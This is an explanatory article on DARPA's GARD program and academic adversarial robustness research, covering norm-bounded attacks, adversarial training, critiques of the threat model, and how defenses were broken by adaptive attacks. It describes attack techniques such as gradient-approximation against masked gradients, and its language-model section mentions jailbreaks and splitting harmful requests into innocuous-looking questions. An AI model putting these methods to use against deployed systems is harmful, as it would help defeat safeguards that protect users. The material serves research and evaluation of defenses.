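# DARPA's influence on academic adversarial robustness research, and its critics

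## What is adversarial robustness, and what did DARPA's GARD program ask for?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. It grew into a large research field after 2013, when researchers showed that neural networks with excellent test scores failed on pictures that had barely changed. From 2019 to 2024, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, ran Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program that paid mostly university teams to work on defenses. By then, some researchers in the field thought they and their colleagues were studying an artificial problem, and some thought defenses were tested badly. Most of these critics criticized the field, not DARPA, and DARPA made several of the same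 complaints when it asked for proposals.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A neural network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern, the picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

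Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation is mostly about the number of pixels. Suppose a model adds up weighted pixel values. An attacker who shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, each in the most harmful direction, changes the total by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of the weights. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifts too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the output. The researchers argued that neural networks, though more complicated, behave enough like a weighted sum for this attack to work.

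The general definition does not require the change to be small. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", said in a lecture that the field had no agreed definition and that the one he preferred did not mention small or imperceptible changes. Most academic work has used a narrower definition because it is easy to write down and measure.

That version starts from a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Here the attacker may add a perturbation δ to an input x as long as its size, measured by a fixed mathematical distance, does not exceed a limit ε. This is a norm-bounded perturbation. The attacker's problem is then:

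maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the model's loss, a number that rises as the output gets further from the true label y, and θ is the model's parameters. The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A quick attack computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, then changes each pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the image back within distance ε of the original.

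The usual limit is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard of defended models that uses this limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger pictures of ImageNet. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the leaderboard's most commonly reported setting, but argues that it is unrealistically strong because simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. Researchers were still using it in November 2026, for instance in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026).

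What the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute the harmful direction exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do to a commercial system, and recent ones often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Even so, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, told researchers to assume an attacker who knows everything about the defense, because a long-standing principle of computer security holds that a defender cannot reasonably expect the workings of a defense to stay secret. They added that robustness in a white-box test implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the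 reverse.

Two other kinds of attack come up often in DARPA's plans. A physical attack alters objects in the world rather than the digital file. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition, and put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misreads them. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen trigger pattern appears (a "backdoor").

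### Adversarial training

The defense that has lasted best is adversarial training, which means training a model on the worst perturbed inputs that can be found within the allowed limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

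The inner part is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer part is ordinary training on the most damaging altered images the attacker can find. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image on CIFAR-10, so the method takes several times as much computation as normal training.

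This setup is appealing because if the inner maximum is small, no perturbation within the limit can do much damage, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to look for it. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD gets close enough. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that it kept ending at nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that other attacks that follow the gradient won't do much better, but it doesn't rule out a worse perturbation.

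On CIFAR-10, their network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step white-box PGD attack at a limit of 8, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8%. They called this robustness a significant gain but "still far from satisfactory".

Defended models have become more robust since then, but they lose accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 defended CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. Their mean accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 53.44%. The most robust model reached 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, 5.9 points below the best undefended model. Even the most robust model therefore misclassifies about a quarter of the images in an easy ten-class task under a perturbation of about 3%. NIST considers it an open problem to design models that resist such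 attacks without losing accuracy.

### How DARPA funds research

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Outside organizations do all the research, and DARPA has about 100 program managers and an annual budget of roughly $3.5 billion (DARPA, 2020). The managers come from universities, companies and government, and typically serve less than five years (DARPA, *Program Managers*). Each manager thinks up programs and sets their milestones. Programs last three to five years on average (DARPA, *Our Research*).

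DARPA opens a program publicly by issuing a solicitation, formally called a Broad Agency Announcement, that states what it will fund. Teams submit proposals, and DARPA pays the teams it selects, which it calls performers, through contracts, grants or similar agreements. The work then runs in phases, each with its own targets.

GARD supervised academic groups more closely than most research grants do. Funded teams had to submit quarterly technical reports and monthly financial reports, hold a monthly call with the program manager, and attend evaluation meetings twice a year. Hava Siegelmann launched GARD as its program manager. Bruce Draper of Colorado State University had taken over by the time of the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview, *Episode 6*.

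### What the solicitation asked for

Siegelmann publicly justified the program by saying that people had "rushed ahead" with machine learning while paying little attention to its weaknesses. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) used the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software took it for a 45 mph speed limit. The solicitation, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), followed on February 12 and is considerably more technical.

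DARPA's GARD announcement opens by describing an arms race that defenders were losing. New attacks kept getting around published defenses, and researchers were becoming pessimistic. Some recent theory even suggested that attacks on deep neural networks were unavoidable. DARPA thought adversarial training was promising because it is designed to work against any attack algorithm that stays within a set limit on how much the input changes. But it was slow, and it protected a model only against changes measured by one predetermined metric, so an attacker could still succeed with changes that the metric did not capture.

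DARPA's other complaints were broader. The field had no comprehensive theory of why models are vulnerable, and most defenses worked only against particular attacks. Researchers concentrated on still images, often in datasets too simple to be very informative about large systems. They had not studied physical attacks extensively, though DARPA considered these "of prime importance to real systems". Papers often assumed that attackers had unlimited computing time. The usual tests of robustness relied on "simplistic measures" with little relevance to security.

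DARPA set three objectives for GARD: a theoretical foundation for defensible machine learning, defenses general enough to cover broad categories of attack, and a way to evaluate defenses in realistic scenarios. It ruled out research that dealt only with defenses against specific attacks.

GARD separated the teams that built defenses from those that tested them, and no organization could win awards for both roles. DARPA planned to fund several defense teams, which would work on theory, algorithms or both, and one evaluation team, which would build the testbed and implement the attacks and baseline defenses. A separate government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the evaluations. Everyone would work from published attacks.

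In one scenario from Armory, the testbed that GARD researchers built, the system being tested classifies overhead images in real time while a human operator watches it passively or not at all. The images come from a public dataset with 45 types of scene and 700 pictures of each. Armory included a trained baseline model so that teams could spend their time on the defense.

GARD was to last 48 months. Phase 1 ran for 12 months and covered single sensors, such as one camera or one microphone. Phase 2 took 18 months and added multiple sensors of the same kind, combined attacks and backdoors. Phase 3, also 18 months, moved to mixed sensors, such as audio with video, and to defenses that adapt or gather more data while under attack. DARPA listed black-box attacks as an added difficulty for Phase 2 and white-box attacks as a further one for Phase 3. Academic papers usually begin with white-box attacks,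 so the attacks in GARD's early phases could be easier to defend against than those in a normal conference paper.

GARD's requirements were harder in other respects. Every team building defense algorithms had to work on still images, at the scale of ImageNet or larger, and on audio or video. Teams could also add another modality, such as text, infrared or LIDAR. DARPA wanted defenses for systems that locate objects or make predictions, as well as for classifiers. At least one evaluation per phase had to take place in the physical world, and the rest would use digital or simulated scenarios. That was a modest quota, but most of the literature at the time had no physical tests.

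DARPA excluded attacks on military and other government systems from GARD, along with military datasets, on the ground that the program was basic research. It also excluded privacy attacks, data theft, ordinary cybersecurity, game theory in general and robustness to random noise. Random noise differs from an attack because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. DARPA also ruled out methods that only detect attacks, although a defense could include detection.

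DARPA counted publishable papers as a sign of progress for the theory teams. In Phase 2, it expected each team to produce at least two papers with general results for the research community. A professor could do this work within the normal academic system of students and conferences.

### The two success measures

DARPA judged defenses mainly by two ratios, which it built from four accuracies:

- N is accuracy without an attack and without a defense.
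- P is accuracy under attack without a defense.
- B is accuracy under attack with the baseline defense, meaning an existing method.
- M is accuracy under attack with the new defense.

The Defense Figure of Merit is DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P). It gives the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers, so 1 is a perfect score. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense is DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P). It compares the new defense's recovery with the baseline's, and anything above 1 is an improvement. DARPA set these targets:

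| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: DFOM / DIBD | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Audio and video: DFOM / DIBD | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The following numbers and algebra are an illustration, not DARPA's own. Suppose an image classifier gets 90% right normally (N = 90) and 10% under attack (P = 10). The baseline defense raises accuracy under attack to 40% (B = 40), and a new defense raises it to 50% (M = 50).

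DFOM = (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 40/80 = 0.50

DIBD = (50 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 40/30 = 1.33

The new defense passes Phase 1, narrowly on the second measure. To pass Phase 2, it would have to get above 70%, which is hard but possible. Even a perfect defense would fail Phase 3, which requires a DIBD above 3. Undoing the attack completely would bring accuracy back to 90%, for a DIBD of 80/30 = 2.67.

DIBD is the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's DFOM. A defense normally cannot recover more than all of the lost accuracy, so its DFOM is at most 1, and DIBD is at most 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. DIBD can therefore exceed 3 only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and it can exceed 100, as the audio and video targets require, only if the baseline recovers less than 1%.

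Real results suggest that this constraint is serious. Mądry and colleagues report figures for CIFAR-10 that give N = 95.2 and B = 45.8. If the attack reduces an undefended network to random guessing, which is 10% accuracy with ten classes, adversarial training recovers 42% of the lost accuracy and the highest possible DIBD is 2.38. If the undefended network falls to zero, the maximum is 2.08. The Phase 3 image target was therefore out of reach on CIFAR-10, the field's favourite benchmark, before GARD started. A team could meet it only where adversarial training did much worse, perhaps in the physical scenarios.

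The audio and video target is also sensitive to small changes in the baseline's result. With N − P at 80 points, as in the example, the baseline may recover at most 0.8 points, or 8 recordings in a test of 1,000. Two recordings more or fewer would move the score by a fifth or more. DARPA probably expected very weak baselines, since it noted that the audio literature was a fraction of the size of the image literature and contained no physical attacks or defenses.

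DARPA said it would weigh the targets against other factors, including computing requirements, energy use and how much the attacker needed to know. It also recognized that scores vary with the sample of inputs, and required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. That phrase could mean that nine in ten samples must reach the target, or that only one in ten must, which would be a far easier test.

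The solicitation gives one example of a baseline, "the Madry defense", which is adversarial training, with a perturbation size that depends on the dataset. DARPA had criticized this method a few pages earlier for protecting models in a single metric, but it was also the strongest general method available. GARD therefore compared new defenses with a method designed for bounded perturbations, although DARPA had set up the program to get beyond them.

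## Does robustness to small, bounded perturbations matter in practice?

In July 2018, seven months before DARPA published the GARD solicitation, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defending against adversarial examples had little to do with security. One of the five researchers was Goodfellow, who had helped popularize the bounded setting. They objected to the many papers that gave security as their motive and then defended against norm-bounded perturbations, not to older work on spam filters and malware detectors. They counted well over fifty papers with nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model makes a mistake. They asked which attackers would ever be in that position.

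### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
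| Any input that looks real to a person | Someone on a banned list who disguises their face to get past cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The first row is the closest match to the academic rules, and it is the only one that could not be filled. Attackers often benefit from being less conspicuous, but they rarely have to be invisible. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a badly cropped picture. A spammer who puts an advertisement into an image makes the image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

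The examples researchers used to motivate the bounded setting did not fit it well either. Some papers imagined a driver who subtly alters a license plate to fool traffic cameras. A misread plate would only send the photo to a human reviewer, and the driver would do better with a clear spray that makes the plate unreadable in any photograph. The most common example was the stop sign, which DARPA later used to publicize GARD. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The stickers in published sign attacks were easy to see anyway. Signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and misread signs even if no one attacks it.

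This argument works better against tiny perturbations than against physical attacks in general. People notice a fallen sign and put it back up, while a sticker that only confuses machines might stay on a sign for months. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that subtlety can prolong an attack. Their criticism is therefore weaker against GARD's interest in physical attacks than against its baseline defense.

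Even if an attacker needed an invisible change, a norm would be a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but in most pictures it counts as a large perturbation under any of the usual norms. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give an example of the opposite problem. They altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways and measured each change with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Adding a nearly imperceptible pattern measured 24.3 and removing the ball, which left a strawberry, measured 23.2, so any limit that allows the pattern also allows removing the ball.

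Gilmer and colleagues then proposed a crude check, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to this, and many had made it easier by lowering accuracy on clean data. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, adversarial training raised the error rate on clean images from 4.8% to 12.7%, so an attacker submitting random images would need about 8 tries on average instead of 21.

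Goodfellow disagreed with the other four about this and explained why in a separate subsection. He argued that in security, the total number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find one and repeat it, and that gradient attacks make this very easy on an undefended model. How much clean accuracy to give up should depend on how often attackers are present. One defense beat an undefended model only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time, which is probably far more often than most image classifiers face them.

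Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network had withstood every bounded attack that others had tried on it. When the attacker could change the background freely as long as the digit stayed legible, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

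Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers who claim a security benefit should start from a real system and a realistic attacker, say where the attacker's starting input comes from, and justify any loss of clean accuracy. They admired one paper about a spam filter whose designers had noticed that spammers misspelled the words that gave them away. Researchers who study tiny perturbations for other reasons, they argued, should present the work as machine learning, not security. They also suggested testing defenses on kinds of alteration left out of training, and noted that the best fix may lie outside the model. A voice assistant, for example, could notify its owner whenever it receives a command. In its solicitation, DARPA made a similar but milder complaint about defenses tied to one metric.

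In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an alternative, a contest with no limit on the perturbation. The defending model labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers get the full model and may submit any picture. They win if human judges unanimously see a bird where the model confidently reports a bicycle, or the reverse. A model may abstain on every attack, but on no more than 20% of a set of clean pictures. The first defense to last 90 days without a confident mistake would win half the prize money.

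The organizers started with a warm-up against fixed attacks, one of which cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 1.6%. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained model that scored 100% on all of them, according to the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* page. The organizers wrote there that they were preparing to launch the full contest, but they seem never to have launched it. The code last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* listing. The full contest would have tested directly whether methods from the bounded setting also work outside it.

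### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues mostly reasoned about what attackers would want, while Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The team included researchers from Meta, the antivirus company Norton and the startup Robust Intelligence. They got the idea shortly after a 2022 seminar where several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The seminar had opened with the results of Kathrin Grosse's survey of machine learning practitioners, who apparently did not see most of the attacks in the literature as a problem.

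The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, its detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing samples. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that phishers have known for decades.

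This sample consists of pages that made the detector uncertain. It would not include a page that fooled the detector completely, so the most effective attacks are the most likely to be missing.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Academic papers usually judge an attack by how many queries it needs, but here the count was a bad guide to how long people had worked, since the winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

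Another of their cases was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the deep learning in the last layer, so an academic attack on a single model skips most of the work a spammer would have to do.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is a stronger title than the paper's evidence supports. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Whether attackers use gradients is also a separate question from whether they keep perturbations small, since an attacker can use gradients without limiting the perturbation's size. The study is mainly evidence against the assumption that attackers have white-box access and a reason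 to use it.

Later papers have repeated this finding more than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers used gradients to attack a working product, but acknowledged that a real adversary might use trial and error instead. DARPA said in 2025 that nobody had shown such attacks in operational settings.

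Draper, GARD's second manager, thought there was already a real case, telling the Open Source Initiative in the interview that as early as 2017 makers of malicious software had worked out how to fool a company's AI malware detector and had then attacked its customers. The transcript calls the company "Syvance", which is almost certainly Cylance. If so, the public record contradicts Draper on the date and the culprits. Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, published the bypass on July 18, 2019, and Cylance patched it three days later, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, which tracks software vulnerabilities, did not report any criminal use. DARPA had published the solicitation five months before the bypass became public, so this case cannot have prompted the program.

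Skylight's researchers reported that the bypass worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance's internal tests put the success rate at 50%. The attack was not norm-bounded. The altered files had to keep working as malware, but the changes did not have to be small. Gilmer and colleagues had told researchers to study this kind of attack. The CERT Coordination Center treated it as an instance of a general weakness in machine learning and did not expect an easy solution. Draper was right that people can attack commercial models, but a defense against changes up to some limit ε would not have addressed this attack.

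### Models that ignore too much

Training a model to ignore every change within a limit makes sense only if no change within the limit matters. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail even on MNIST, the one dataset where researchers considered bounded robustness close to solved. They took a digit, searched the training data for the most similar image of a different digit (allowing for small rotations, shifts and stretches), and altered the original to look more like it. In one version, which measured changes by the number of pixels altered (the ℓ0 norm), they needed to change about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. In another, they could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

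Forty people then labelled the resulting images. They saw a different digit from the original in 55% of those with a few changed pixels and in 21% of those changed within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The right answer had changed in these cases, so a good model should have changed its answer too.

On the successful ℓ∞ images, five of the six models tested never agreed with the human label, and the sixth agreed 5% of the time. The five included two of the best defenses for that norm but also an ordinary undefended network, so these images cannot show that robust training made anything worse. The evidence for that comes from the ℓ0 images, where the undefended network agreed with people on 54% and a defense designed for ℓ0 robustness on only 38%, or about 30 and 21 of the 55 images. Another defended model agreed on 58%, slightly more than the undefended network. The experiment clearly shows that robust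 models can be wrong within their own perturbation limit, but it is weaker evidence that robustness causes the errors.

A follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), extended the attack to certified models, which come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the limit changes their answer. The researchers found images within the certified limit that people labelled differently from the model. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its answer even when the right answer had changed.

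How much this matters depends on the perturbation limit. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is about a tenth of the 0.3 that Jacobsen and colleagues used for MNIST, and a change that small will seldom make a picture of a cat look like a dog. Their evidence for natural photographs was the tennis ball example. They advised researchers to choose limits carefully but still considered bounded robustness a useful benchmark.

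### The case for the bounded problem

Defenders of the bounded setting can grant nearly all of this. Their main reply is that bounded robustness is necessary for security, though not sufficient. An attacker who may alter a picture in any way that keeps its content may also alter it slightly, so a model that fails under slight changes is not secure under the realistic rules either. This is sound reasoning about worst-case security, but a company whose attackers use large, obvious changes gains little from bounded robustness until it meets the other necessary conditions too. In the meantime, the defense lowers its model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

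A fixed limit also gives researchers a worst case they can measure and compare. Gilmer and colleagues agreed that clear rules had helped the field grow. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about their paper, suggests that the topic may have become popular because the problem fits in one short equation and requires no domain knowledge. But finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Researchers therefore have to estimate it, and many published defenses later turned out to be much weaker than reported.

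Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the bounded setting as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 this had not happened. The best defenses were trained directly on the bounded-perturbation metric and did not seem to help much against other kinds of attack.

Small perturbations are also worth studying for reasons unrelated to attackers. They show that a network can match people on an ordinary test and still process pictures very differently, which surprised researchers in 2013. Robust models have also had other uses, such as better transfer to new tasks. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to this kind of research, only to calling it security.

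The toy problem is still far from solved. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection gets a quarter of the images wrong under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, a threat model that critics consider too easy on the defender. Its accuracy under attack is about 30 percentage points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, and the real improvement is probably larger because attacks have become stronger.

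### Language models

Much of the field has since moved to large language models (LLMs), and two critics of the bounded setting have come to appreciate its advantages. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who both worked on the MNIST study with Jacobsen, also co-wrote the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It argues that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones, and that another decade of work may produce little.

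With an image classifier, the attacker wants a wrong label and may change each pixel by at most 8/255. With a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a language model past its safeguards, the attacker wants "harmful" output, which has no formal definition. The prompt has no natural limit either. Sometimes the attacker is even allowed to retrain the model, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial.

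The worst case is also harder to find because text is discrete, so following a gradient works poorly. People still write better attacks than automated methods find, so defenders cannot generate the strongest attacks automatically and train on them, as adversarial training does for images. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but that model makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. A model can also appear perfectly safe by refusing every request. Companies update their models without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a month later.

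Rando and colleagues respond to several objections. Some researchers think jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Others argue that companies can make failures rare enough by surrounding a model with filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but say it also stops outsiders from testing the system properly. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack, and Rando and colleagues reply that average behavior has improved but the worst case has barely changed.

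The objection closest to Gilmer and colleagues' argument is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally stopped working on toy ones. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They think demonstrating an attack on a real system is worthwhile when the harm is clear, even if nobody can define it exactly. For scientific understanding, however, they recommend narrow, formal problems, and they give bounded perturbations as the example to follow. They see little hope for the vaguer problems of language model security if researchers cannot make progress on the formal ones.

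## Why did published defenses keep failing, and how should they be tested?

Researchers can only estimate the worst case, even for bounded perturbations, so a defense's published accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its true worst-case accuracy. A better attack can lower that limit.

### How a defense can hide the gradient

The usual white-box attacks follow the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. A defense that makes the gradient unusable can stop these attacks without making the model harder to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking.

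Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. The attack fails, and the model looks robust even though some pictures within the limit still fool it. For example, if the attacker raises a pixel value from 45 to 53, the rounded value goes from 32 to 64, so the defense turns a change of 8 into a change of 32.

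An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it. The attack program runs each picture through the complete defense but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. Rounding changes the picture only slightly, so this gradient is not exact but is accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner generalized this trick in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), using a smooth approximation to compute the gradient for any operation that has no useful gradient of its own.

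"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" described two other ways defenses hide gradients. Some defenses alter each picture at random, so a gradient computed for one alteration is a poor guide to the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many alterations. Other defenses put the picture through a long chain of computation before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous as it passes back through the chain. In that case, the attacker can rewrite the problem in other variables or approximate the whole chain with something simpler.

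Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness. They left out two others with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the threat model in each original paper. The other two defenses, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it, held up.

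Some of the original papers contained warning signs. Thermometer encoding, a defense Goodfellow helped design, replaces each pixel value with a string of on-off values. In its designers' tests, pictures made to fool a different model did more damage than a white-box attack on the defended model, even though a white-box attack should be stronger. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was much weaker than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training alone, because the designers had trained the model against a weak attack. Another defense randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers dismissed an attack that allowed for more of the randomness as "computationally impossible", but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later carried one out.

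### The 2019 guidance

In February 2019, Carlini and eight colleagues from Google, MIT and the University of Tübingen turned these lessons into general advice. The group included Goodfellow and Mądry, who had built defenses, as well as people known for breaking them.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" gives three reasons for studying robustness. The first is that someone may attack the system, although the paper concedes that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. The second is to find out how badly a system can fail. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search might find it quickly. The third is to measure how far models still are from human abilities. The right test depends on the reason, so a team protecting a spam filter from outsiders should not run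 the same test as a team studying the worst case for a car's vision system.

Carlini and colleagues wanted a precise threat model. Without one, a defense either cannot be refuted by any experiment or can be refuted by a trivial one. Attackers must also stay within the threat model. If a defense is claimed to be robust to changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, fooling it with a bigger change is useful to know about but does not refute the claim. The defender may keep a secret only if, like a cryptographic key, it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. For example, a defense may use new random numbers for every picture, but it may not rely on a fixed set of numbers added to every output, because an attacker can work them out and subtract them.

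Above all, Carlini and colleagues demanded adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. After finishing a defense, its designers should try as hard as they can to break it. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because researchers tuned them against earlier defenses. Carlini and colleagues considered tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

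They also listed simple checks, most of which test the attack. If one of those fails, the defense's good score may come from a bad attack.

| What should happen | What it suggests if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation limit grows | The attack is faulty, since without a limit the attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
| A larger limit never makes the attack less successful | The attack is faulty, since every change allowed before is still allowed |
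| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box ones | The defense is probably masking gradients |
| An attack with many steps beats an attack with one step | The longer attack is getting stuck or has a bug |
| Doubling the number of steps does not help the attack | The attack was stopping too early |
| Random search finds nothing that the other attacks missed | The other attacks are searching badly |
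| The attack works once the defensive parts are gone | Something other than the defense is interfering with the attack |

Some reported results are mathematically impossible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every picture solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow the list mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every check and some of the strongest defenses, including adversarial training, did not. Carlini and colleagues also asked designers to release their code and trained models. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defenses than testing them. Few papers re-examined old defenses, about one for every ten that proposed new ones.

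### Thirteen more defenses

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from three top conferences, almost all of which had already been tested this way, and got past every one. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

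One of the thirteen, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Under its designers' own attack, it kept 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, or 50% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions per step and reduced these figures to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net made it less robust.

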